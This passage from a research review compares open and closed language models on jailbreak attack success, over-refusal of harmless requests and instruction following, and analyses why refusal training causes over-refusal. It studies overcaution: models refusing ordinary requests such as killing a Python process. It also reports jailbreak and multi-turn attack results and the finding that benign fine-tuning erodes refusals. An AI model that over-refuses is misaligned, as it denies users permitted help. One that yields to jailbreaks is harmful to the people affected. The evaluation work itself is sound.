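The remedy is to choose the mixture on one set of prompts and report results on another. HarmBench provides 100 behaviours for development and 410 for the final test, and its rules forbid tuning on the test behaviours or on others with the same meaning. Mazeika and colleagues also recommend a separate judge for the final evaluation, because several earlier studies optimised their methods against the same measure they reported.

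Testing a model on new prompts from the same source as its training data is a weaker check than testing it on prompts from elsewhere. After training on WildJailbreak, the 7-billion-parameter model in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* gave harmful answers to 1.7% of the unseen jailbreaks in WildJailbreak's own evaluation set. On a separate collection of jailbreaks written by people, the attack success rate (ASR) was 14.0%.

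## How do models differ before any corrective training?

A model's *baseline profile* is its set of scores on jailbreak resistance, over-refusal and instruction following before a developer tries to correct any of them. Most models have already had instruction tuning by then, usually with some safety data, so the profile reflects an earlier developer's choices. Profiles vary so much that no single corrective dataset suits every model. Extra refusal examples may help a model that answers harmful requests, but they are likely to worsen over-refusal in a model that already refuses too much.

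### An audit of 21 open models

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 instruction-tuned models with public weights. Seventeen have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest has 72 billion. Each model answered prompts from OR-Bench, XSTest and two sets about demographic groups, ToxiGen and BOLD. ToxiGen mixes hateful statements with harmless ones, and BOLD consists mainly of harmless text openings from Wikipedia. The models always chose the most probable next token. The figures below use the labels of one judge, Llama-3.3-70B. A second judge's labels matched these closely on refusals but not on harm.

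The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench) | Harmful prompts answered unsafely (OR-Bench) | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.22% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 8.89% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.00% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.56% |

On OR-Bench, Llama and Falcon were cautious and DeepSeek was permissive. Qwen did well both at accepting harmless prompts and at avoiding unsafe answers to harmful ones, while Airavata did badly at both. Qwen-2.5-32B, a larger model in the audit, did better still, refusing 0.17% of the harmless prompts and giving no unsafe answers to the harmful ones. Mistral-7B was the only model on the Pareto frontier that refused fewer harmless prompts, but it answered 13.8% of the harmful prompts unsafely.

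A model's refusal rate on harmless prompts can vary widely between tests. Airavata refused about 41% of them on OR-Bench and 50% on ToxiGen but under 2% on XSTest, so a developer who used only XSTest would have missed its main fault, over-refusal.

Averages can also hide a weakness on one subject. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of all harmless ToxiGen prompts but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Airavata answered 4.2% of all harmful ToxiGen prompts unsafely but 9.0% of those about mental disability. Cui and colleagues found similar variation in the hard subset of OR-Bench, where Claude-3-opus refused 91.0% of harmless prompts overall but 39.2% of those on sexual topics.

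The harmful prompts that Al Hasan and Biswas took from OR-Bench and XSTest are direct requests, although they call them "adversarial". Cui and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of OR-Bench, treating them as a separate, worst-case problem. The audit therefore measures over-refusal and responses to direct harmful requests, but not jailbreak resistance or instruction following. A model with almost no unsafe answers in the table may still answer unsafely when a user disguises the same request.

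### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

Al Hasan and Biswas found a near-zero correlation in their audit (−0.032 on OR-Bench) and concluded that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no indication of its vulnerability to harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.89 and drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, that in most models greater safety comes with more over-refusal.

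The signs of the two correlations can't be compared directly. Cui's team compared refusals of harmful prompts with refusals of harmless ones, so a trade-off appears as a positive correlation. The audit compared refusals with unsafe answers, so an equally strong trade-off would appear as a correlation near −0.9.

These different measures explain part of the disagreement. A model that refuses readily scores high on both of Cui's measures, which raises the correlation between them.

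The harmless prompts also differed. Cui's team used the hard subset, which they acknowledge exaggerates over-refusal in the models whose refusals were used to define it. Claude-2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard subset but 73% of the full set. The audit's narrow confidence intervals imply that it used all 80,000 harmless prompts, most of which are much easier than the hard subset.

The two studies also tested different groups of models. Ten of the audit's 21 models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts, so those ten varied little on that measure. The models Cui tested included several generations of closed models, which differed much more in how often they refused harmful prompts.

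The audit's reported correlation of −0.032 depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the published figures give −0.40. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is about −0.31 with Airavata included. (The full table has 22 rows, and the reported correlation matches the 21 that remain after removing the judge, Llama-3.3-70B.) Neither alternative is statistically significant, but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval around the reported correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. The audit is therefore compatible with a moderate trade-off as well as with none, and its claim that the two errors are effectively independent is too strong. It does count against a trade-off as strong as the one in Cui's data.

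Even with a correlation of 0.89, individual models can depart far from the trend. GPT-4-turbo and a later version of GPT-3.5-turbo each refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, but GPT-4-turbo accepted 3.5% of the harmful prompts and GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 37.9%. GPT-4-turbo was also one of the three models that voted on which prompts were harmless, which may have lowered its measured over-refusal rate. Its advantage on harmful prompts is still too large to ignore. Developers need to measure both kinds of error, whichever correlation is more accurate.

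A trade-off can exist within each model even when the correlation across models is weak. The earlier threshold picture, in which a model refuses any request whose apparent risk is high enough, shows why. The table shows three hypothetical models that differ in how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Each starts with its threshold halfway between the two groups, and its developer then lowers the threshold by 0.5.

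| Separation | Harmful answered, before | Harmless refused, before | Harmful answered, after | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 7% | 7% | 2% | 16% |

In the "before" columns, the model that refuses the most harmless requests also answers the most harmful ones, so comparing these models shows no trade-off. Within each row, however, a gain in safety brings more over-refusal. Real models differ both in how well they separate harmful from harmless requests and in their threshold for refusing. The effects of these two differences can partly cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero between safety and over-refusal.

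Cui and colleagues saw the trade-off within individual models when they added a system prompt that asked for answers to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and about 55 points on harmless ones. The trade-off was much better for Mistral-large, whose refusal rate rose by about 20 points on harmful prompts and only about 10 on harmless ones.

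### Four profiles on all three behaviours

Few studies report jailbreak resistance, over-refusal and instruction following for the same untreated models. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an automated method for choosing safety training, reports all three for four recent models: Qwen3.6-27B, Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Safin-1. The four models chosen had very different starting levels of safety. The table gives their scores before any of the new training. The XSTest score is the share of harmless prompts that a model answered fully, and the IFEval score is the share of prompts for which it met every constraint under the loose rule.

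| Model | WildJailbreak ASR | HarmBench ASR | XSTest answered | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11.05% | 3.75% | 96.0% | 92.4% |
| Ministral | 85.15% | 53.50% | 96.0% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek | 35.15% | 33.25% | 96.4% | 94.6% |
| Safin | 2.10% | 0.25% | 88.4% | 85.6% |

Qwen has the most even profile. It follows constraints well and rarely refuses harmless prompts. Its clearest weakness in the table is in handling disguised harmful requests, since about one jailbreak in nine succeeds.

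Ministral gives harmful answers to most jailbreaks and to more than half of the HarmBench prompts. It also breaks at least one constraint in about a fifth of the IFEval prompts. Its high XSTest score is weak evidence that it can tell harmless requests from harmful ones, because a model that answers almost everything will also answer harmless requests.

DeepSeek follows constraints best of the four models and over-refuses the least, but about a third of harmful prompts succeed on each test. Disguising a harmful request seems to matter less for this model than its general tendency to comply with such requests, although the comparison is rough because the two tests use different prompts. Some of its HarmBench failures may also be less dangerous than the score suggests, because the scores are consistent with a test on all 400 text behaviours, a quarter of which ask for copyrighted material.

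Safin has the opposite problem. It resists nearly all the harmful prompts in the table but does not fully answer 29 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, compared with 10 for Qwen. It also breaks a constraint in about one in seven IFEval prompts. Training it on more refusal examples could worsen its over-refusal, and these tests show little harmful compliance for that training to correct.

Qwen and Ministral answer the same share of harmless prompts, yet jailbreaks succeed almost eight times as often against Ministral. Good instruction following does not imply safety either, since DeepSeek has the highest IFEval score and the second-highest attack success rates. Four models chosen for their variety are too few to establish a general relationship, but these results show that a developer cannot infer one score from another.

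A model with low attack success rates in the table can still be vulnerable to stronger attacks. Zheng and colleagues tried an automated attacker that adapts its requests over several turns. It succeeded on 64.8% of requests against Safin, 80.5% against Qwen, and all or almost all against the other two models. Attacks aimed at the models' written reasoning succeeded at least 72% of the time against every model. Safin's baseline jailbreak resistance therefore looks excellent or poor depending on the attack.

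### What developers of closed models report

For comparison, Zheng and colleagues ran the same multi-turn attack on four leading models, including the closed models GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Opus 5. Its success rate ranged from 56.7% on GPT-5.6-Luna to 84.8%. Before any corrective training, the success rates on Qwen and Safin fell within the range for these much more prominent models.

Most other information about closed models comes from system cards, in which companies describe a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful with legitimate ones. OpenAI built these tests around difficult conversations of the kind found in real use and ran them without the separate safeguards used in its products. The company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

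OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison may overstate the progress because, according to the system card, attacker models wrote the fixed jailbreak prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. An earlier model's low score is therefore partly a result of how the test was built. To check whether Astra's resistance generalises, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data.

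Anthropic's results are more mixed. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A stricter threshold would produce this pattern. For the more capable Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal across its usual policy areas, but also some worse responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Over-refusal remained rare in Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic described its safety results as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

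A refusal in a closed product may not come from the model. When Fable 5 launched, separate safeguards passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that these safeguards were deliberately cautious and sometimes caught harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Retraining the model would not correct these errors, because the safeguards cause them. Published profiles also go out of date quickly. By November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next system card in the series in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

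OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models with their own prompts, policies and scoring rules. Readers can therefore use the figures to see whether a company's new model improves on its predecessor, but not to rank the companies against each other or against the open models above.

### Where do baseline profiles come from?

Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the differences mainly to post-training, the instruction tuning and other training done after pretraining. They argue that behavior differs between model families but is similar across generations and sizes within a family, so one model is a reasonable guide to the others in its family.

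Their data support this for Qwen but not for Llama. On ToxiGen, three generations of 7-billion-parameter Qwen models refused 3.2%, 2.7% and 3.3% of harmless prompts. The rates for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models of similar size were 6.6%, 17.1% and 8.6%. The differences between the two families were not statistically significant for over-refusal (p = 0.07) or unsafe answers (p = 0.14).

OR-Bench shows even larger changes within families. On its hard subset, the over-refusal rate fell from 96.0% in Llama-2-70B to 37.7% in Llama-3-70B and 3.0% in Llama-3.1-70B. In Gemini, the rate rose from 9.7% in 1.0 Pro to 88.0% in 1.5 Pro, while the model became much safer on harmful prompts. Knowing a model's family is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model itself.

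These reversals are compatible with the claim that post-training matters, since a developer can change the safety data between releases. Models that share a base provide stronger evidence. DeepSeek made its 32-billion-parameter R1 model by further training Qwen2.5-32B, which is also the base of the Qwen-2.5-32B model in the same audit. Both finished models refused under 0.2% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, but the DeepSeek model answered 15.7% of the harmful ones unsafely, while the Qwen model answered none of them unsafely. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Apertus's over-refusal rose steeply during instruction tuning, which also suggests that post-training matters.

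Post-training does not explain all the differences between models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied how models differ after the same safety training. They used 25 *data recipes*, different ways of selecting and mixing pretraining text. For each recipe, they took three models of 1 billion parameters, each pretrained with a different *seed*, a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the data. They then gave each of these 75 base models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models.

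Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the share of answers that were not refusals, then correlated these shares between pairs of models. A high correlation means that both models tend to refuse the same prompts. The figures below correct for the randomness of sampling only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
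|---|---|
| Pretraining data and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models built on the same pretraining run share most of their weaknesses. Models from different runs on the same data share fewer, and changing the data as well makes little further difference. Of the prompts that defeated one model at least nine times in ten, 75.0% also defeated a second model from the same run that often, compared with 60.9% for a model from a different run on the same data and 58.7% for a model trained on different data.

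Repeating a run with the same seed did not exactly reproduce its weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more with identical starting weights and data order, and the resulting models had an average correlation of only 0.844 with each other and the original. Small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations were apparently enough to change the result, so which jailbreaks work on a model depends partly on chance.

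Two models can fail equally often on different prompts, so how often jailbreaks succeed is a separate question from which ones succeed. Pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation in the overall success rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. These shares are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data's share. Still, pretraining data seems to affect how often models fail far more than which prompts they fail on.

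This split is consistent with post-training being important. All 150 models had the same safety examples, so the 19% measures only the effect of shuffling them. The study was not designed to measure how much the rate would change if the safety training itself differed, as it does between Llama and DeepSeek models.

Chang and colleagues tested whether their main finding depended on one safety dataset. For the three base models from one data recipe, they replaced the safety examples in SFT with the same number from other public datasets and left the DPO stage unchanged. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.175 with the original data and by 0.178 with the replacement data, so the effect persisted. This result concerns only which prompts succeed, so it is not evidence that the choice of safety data has little effect on how often a model fails.

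One weakness of the study is that its judge missed many refusals. The judge put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which a check against human labels reduced to 27.8%. The pattern still appeared when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, although the gap was smaller than under the judge. It also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. No one has yet run the same experiment on models as large as those companies deploy, partly because each pretraining run would be so expensive.

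The findings limit what a developer can infer about one model from testing another. The most successful of 91 jailbreak templates remained the most successful in 67% of cases when only the order of post-training changed, but in 27% after a new pretraining run. When the researchers compared the average rates of two data recipes using one model from each, they ranked the recipes wrongly 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. A developer who moves to a new base model therefore has to measure its profile again, even if the data and safety training stay the same.

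## Why does training a model to refuse harm make it refuse harmless requests?

Refusal training shows a model which prompts to refuse, but not which part of each prompt makes it harmful. The model can therefore learn a rule that fits the training examples but also makes it refuse harmless requests. Researchers have traced this error to harmless wording in the harmful prompts, to how similar the refusals are to each other, and to the way a model represents prompts internally. Each explanation gives a different reason why a model might refuse the question "How do I kill a Python process?"

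### Harmless wording in harmful prompts

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. In a request that opens politely and asks for help making a fake testimonial video, only the word "fake" signals deception. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that a model trained to refuse this request also learns to associate refusal with the polite opening and with making videos. They call such harmless wording a *refusal trigger*.

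Suppose a safety dataset includes the question "How do I shut down a hospital's computers?" Apart from the mention of a hospital, it resembles the Python question in form and subject. A model trained to refuse the hospital question might then refuse the Python question too. It would be less likely to refuse the Python question if its safety data never mentioned computers.

Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the triggers. For each harmful training prompt, GPT-4o listed the harmless events and then rewrote the prompt, changing only what was necessary to remove the harm. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents "legally and securely". The researchers gave GPT-4o the rewritten prompt and repeated the extraction if it did not answer. This produced 248 triggers. GPT-4o also reworded each trigger at three levels. Level 1 rewordings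 kept every entity and action, level 2 rewordings could drop one, and level 3 rewordings could drop any number.

The safety training combined two losses, with a weight α that sets the emphasis on refusal:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{harmful, refuse}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{harmless, answer}}$$

The starting model was a version of Llama 3 that other developers had altered to refuse very little. It refused 3.6% of the triggers before training and 71.4% after SFT with α = 0.2. It then also refused 70.6% of level 1 rewordings, 64.3% of level 2 and 45.4% of level 3. Refusal therefore spread to harmless versions of the training prompts, but became less frequent as the wording moved further from the original. With α = 1 (training on refusals alone), the model refused all the triggers and 96.4% of the level 3 rewordings. It was probably refusing almost everything at that setting, so the result is weak evidence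 about triggers.

Xue and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in ordinary requests. They trained Llama 2 on refusals alone and gave it prompts from Koala, a collection of everyday user requests. The prompts that the model refused were more similar to the triggers than the prompts that it answered. The researchers measured this similarity using the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that represent a text at a given token and layer. They compared these lists by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For each prompt, they used the final token, averaged over layers from the 15th onward, and kept the 5 to 20 most similar triggers.

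This result has another possible explanation. The hidden state at the end of a prompt partly reflects whether the model is about to refuse, and this model refused about 95% of the triggers. Two prompts may have similar hidden states only because the model will refuse both. Measuring their similarity before the safety training would avoid this problem.

The stronger evidence comes from changing the training data. If triggers cause over-refusal, pairing them with helpful answers should reduce it, because the model can no longer use the harmless wording to decide when to refuse. Xue and colleagues kept the harmful examples the same and compared their 248 triggers, used as *trigger-matched benign data*, with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table shows the results of SFT on the altered Llama 3 model.

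| Harmless data in training | Everyday requests refused (Koala) | School maths refused (GSM8K) | Database questions refused (SQL-1K) | Hard borderline prompts refused (OR-Bench) | Harmful prompts not refused (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 0% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 Alpaca examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

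The matched data caused far fewer false refusals but a somewhat higher attack success rate. Results for a Qwen model were similar. With matched data, it refused 15.0% of everyday requests and 4.9% of the harmful prompts succeeded, compared with 43.3% and 0.5% with Alpaca. Attack success rose more when the researchers trained Llama 3 by reinforcement learning. Matched data then cut refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts from 98.5% to 57.1%, but raised attack success on SORRY-Bench from 8.2% to 25.3%.

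In the SFT runs, Xue and colleagues' method did not bring refusals below the starting level on any test, although they write that it does. Most of the over-refusal on OR-Bench remained.

The Alpaca results are suspiciously bad. After training on 22,000 helpful answers, the model refused 96% of school maths problems. Triggers can't fully explain this, since these problems share little wording with harmful requests. Xue and colleagues attribute the improvement on maths and database questions to words such as "drop" and "execute", which sound dangerous only in some contexts. This makes sense for database commands, and would for "kill" in the Python question, but not for arithmetic. The two sets of harmless examples also differ in size, source and style, so their similarity to the harmful prompts may not explain the whole gap.

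A better-controlled comparison used the reworded triggers as training data. Refusals of Koala prompts rose from 21.1% with the original triggers to 54.6% with level 2 rewordings and 60.3% with level 3. The attack success rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% with level 2 and 4.2% with level 3. All three sets came from the same harmful prompts, so this is good evidence that close matching matters. The first jump is still surprisingly large, because level 2 rewordings drop at most one detail. Xue and colleagues report one figure per condition with no error range, so it is hard to tell how much of the jump is due to chance.

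Other studies fit the idea that models learn to associate refusal with more than dangerous words. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, all four models answered every request for a definition, including one about the chemical composition of sarin, a nerve agent. But DeepSeek-Coder fully refused 64% of questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's social security number. That question has no word as alarming as "sarin", but it differs from a harmful request only in the name. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not have these models' safety data.

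A prompt's style can apparently also trigger refusals, which would explain why the *WILDTEAMING at Scale* model trained on only the harmful half of the data refused so many harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks.

### Repetitive refusals

Developers tend to pair widely varying harmful prompts with much the same refusal. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, argue that this repetition leads to over-refusal. SFT trains the model to predict the answer, not the prompt. If thousands of prompts lead to "I'm sorry, but", the model can reduce its training error by making that opening more likely in general, and learning what the harmful prompts have in common then reduces the error less. A slight resemblance to a harmful request, such as the word "kill" in the Python question, might then trigger the stock refusal.

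To measure repetition, Liu and colleagues took about 100,000 answers from each of three safety datasets and 100,000 from general instruction data. One of their measures was *token entropy*,

$$H_1=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of all tokens that are token *i*. Entropy is low when a few tokens make up most of the text. They also calculated the number of different two-token sequences as a share of all such sequences, which is low when the same phrases recur.

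| Answers from | Token entropy | Distinct two-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 4.8% |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 15.2% |
| Tülu 3, safety examples | 10.05 | 10.3% |
| Tülu 3, general examples | 12.05 | 20.5% |

If the logarithm is to base 2, an entropy of 12.05 is equivalent to an even choice among about 4,200 tokens, and 9.18 to one among about 580. The abstract presents the WildJailbreak figures as describing safety data in general, but the other two safety datasets are less repetitive. The three average 10.1 for entropy and 10.1% for distinct sequences, so the typical safety dataset has about half the phrase variety of general data. Longer datasets repeat more phrases, which could distort the comparison. However, safety answers also had less varied vocabulary within 50-token segments, a measure that dataset length hardly affects.

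Safety data is clearly more repetitive, but it is much less certain that the repetition causes over-refusal. Liu and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 examples each, with different shares of safety data, and measured how often they refused XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Share of safety data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 63% | 74% | 79% | 84% | 81% | 97% |

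The model refused 63% of the harmless prompts even when trained without safety data, so most of the over-refusal in this experiment must have another source. More importantly, the researchers changed the amount of safety data but not its variety. Training on more refusals could increase over-refusal even if each refusal were worded differently.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They collected the hidden state of each prompt's final token at every layer and used *principal component analysis* to find the directions along which these states varied most. They compared one of the main directions in each model with the corresponding direction in the model trained without safety data. The similarity fell from 1.0 to 0.85 with 40% safety data and to 0.75 with safety data alone.

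Across all 11 trained models, this similarity has a correlation of about −0.94 with the refusal rate. The correlation cannot show that the internal change causes the refusals, because both quantities change as the share of safety data rises, and so would anything else that safety training affects.

Their remedy, called *variance concentration loss*, adds a term to the training objective. According to the abstract, it penalises models whose hidden states vary mainly along a few directions. The printed formula does the opposite:

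$$L_{\text{VCL}}=-\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_d^2}$$

Each σ² measures the variation along one of *d* directions, ordered from largest to smallest, so the fraction is the share of the variation along the *k* largest. When *k* is 1, the loss is −0.6 if the largest direction holds 60% of the variation and −0.8 if it holds 80%. Minimizing the loss therefore favors concentrating the variation in the top *k* directions, which the surrounding text also describes as the aim.

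The remedy seemed to work. The 1-billion-parameter model answered 86% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 51%, and its HarmBench score improved from 0.74 to 0.84. But because the formula rewards what the diagnosis calls harmful, its success cannot confirm the diagnosis. The formula also leaves the repetitive answers in place, so it doesn't test whether more varied refusals would help.

### Do harmless prompts look harmful inside the model?

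Both explanations so far concern the training data. Other research examines what goes wrong inside the model when it refuses the Python question. The model may represent the question as harmful, or it may represent it as harmless and refuse anyway.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) favours the explanation that models mistake harmless requests for harmful ones. The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a property from a model's hidden states, to distinguish 100 harmful prompts from 100 harmless ones. The probes did this well in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but they could not distinguish harmful prompts from 100 harmless OR-Bench prompts that the models had refused. The researchers concluded that borderline prompts lie in a region where harmful and harmless representations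 overlap, so training that pushes harmful prompts towards refusal also pushes borderline ones towards it.

This test is flawed because the models had refused all the harmful prompts in the experiment and answered all the ordinary harmless ones. A probe could therefore separate the two groups by detecting an upcoming refusal rather than harm. It would then group the refused OR-Bench prompts with the harmful ones, which is the result Zhang and colleagues observed.

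Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, avoided this problem by including harmful prompts that the models answered. They also read the hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, including the formatting markers that a chat system adds after the request.

At the end of the request, the hidden states grouped mainly by whether the prompt was harmful, even when the model went on to refuse a harmless prompt or answer a harmful one. At the end of the whole input, they grouped by whether the model refused or answered. A model like this would represent the Python question as harmless when the question ends, then move towards refusal over the next few tokens.

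Zhao and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly. They calculated a *harmfulness direction* as the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless prompts, taken at the end of the request, and obtained a refusal direction in a similar way. Moving a harmless prompt's state along either direction made the model refuse. To distinguish the two directions, they added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Moving the state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while moving it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No".

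In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked what refusal meant in this test. "No" is the answer for a harmless prompt, but pushing the model towards refusal might also produce that word. The unchanged "No" may therefore show that the model still classified the prompt as harmless, or only that the refusal direction favours negative words. In reply, the researchers described the direction as a fairly shallow signal that produces refusal words. The change to "Certainly" is more convincing evidence than the unchanged "No".

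Later work supports the view that models represent harm and refusal separately. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, at every layer of a multilingual model, the internal change accompanying refusal had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm signal. *HARC* (2026) finds that the relationship depends on the layer. The harm and refusal directions diverged most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the general pattern recurred in five model families.

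*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions to examine where this separation comes from. Probes could already detect harm in the base models, and instruction tuning did not consistently make detection easier. In all 18 pairs, however, it strengthened the tendency of certain parts of the network to favour refusal words after harmful prompts. The share of this effect in the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. Safety training seems mainly to connect the model's existing signal of harm to a new response.

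Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that a model's representations of wrongly refused prompts stay near those of answered prompts of the same kind. They gave Llama-3.1-8B tasks such as translating a sentence with sensitive content. The refused translation requests were only slightly displaced from the other translation requests and did not cluster with the refused harmful prompts. The Python question would presumably lie among other programming questions. The direction of the displacement had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. The study included only 48 wrong refusals, and some are debatable because the researchers counted translation as harmless whatever the text.

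A similarity of 0.41 is within the usual range for different kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds, including refusals of unsafe, incomplete and impossible requests, and found that similarities between their directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The directions differed mostly in how they made the model refuse, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing information. This behavior resembles the single threshold described earlier, although the internal structure behind it is more complicated. Several of these studies also found that suppressing refusal inside a model tends to weaken its refusals of harmful requests.

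Weng and colleagues found that harmless prompts a model refused had higher harm scores than harmless prompts it answered. This seems to contradict Zhao's account, but the two findings are compatible if borderline prompts lie between ordinary harmless prompts and harmful ones. If ordinary harmless prompts average 0 on a harm scale and harmful prompts average 1, the Python question might score 0.3. It would be closer to the harmless group, as Zhao and colleagues found, but would still score higher than an ordinary programming question. A refusal mechanism that reacts strongly to small amounts of apparent harm would then make the model refuse it.

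Models may also differ in what their refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the hidden states between matched requests to see which information affected the decision to refuse. In OLMo 3, refusal relied on a narrow harm signal and made little use of the broader moral information that influenced the model's moral judgements. Such a model could refuse the Python question even if it represented that stopping a program hurts nobody. In Llama, refusal drew on broader moral information. The main experiment used 42 pairs of requests in one model, and the comparison with other model families is less thorough.

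### Which explanation fits best?

The explanations are compatible. Triggers could determine which harmless prompts a model refuses, and repetition could make it refuse more readily. Either effect would have to change the model's hidden states, so finding overlap there does not rule out a cause in the training data.

The evidence for triggers is the strongest, because changing the harmless examples changed the refusals. The main experiment did not vary repetition, so that explanation has the weakest evidence. Two changes to a safety dataset would distinguish the explanations more clearly. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the Python question if the number of harmful prompts stays the same.

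| Change to the safety data | If triggers are the cause | If repetition is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the harmful prompts, but write each refusal differently | The model refuses about as often | The model refuses less often |
| Keep the stock refusals, but replace harmful prompts about computers or killing with others | The model refuses less often | The model refuses about as often |

The trigger explanation also predicts that the second experiment would not reduce refusals of unrelated borderline prompts, such as those about fictional characters' private details. If those refusals fell just as much, the wording of the removed prompts would be an unlikely cause.

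To test whether the model mistakes the Python question for a harmful one, researchers could measure the harm signal at the end of the question before and after safety training. They would use a probe trained on harmful and harmless prompts, with both refused and answered examples of each. A large rise in the signal would mean that training had blurred the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. *Contrastive refinement*, which trains a model to represent the two differently, would address that fault directly. If the signal stayed low while refusals increased, the model would already distinguish the two, and training would need to teach it to answer when apparent harm is low.

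## How do safety training and instruction following affect each other?

Safety training and instruction tuning adjust the same weights, so each can disrupt behavior the model learned from the other. Further training on ordinary instructions often weakens refusals, even when every example is harmless. Safety training can also lower a model's score on an instruction-following test, by anywhere from almost nothing to ten or more points, depending on the method and the data.

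### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning a model on harmless instructions can make it less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues first showed this in 2023, when GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat gave more harmful answers after training on Alpaca or Dolly, two sets of general instruction data (recounted in Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). Companies routinely fine-tune finished models on their own data, and few would expect harmless training questions to affect refusals.

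Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, making 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most runs used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each LoRA run used only 1,600 examples. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of direct harmful requests that a model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

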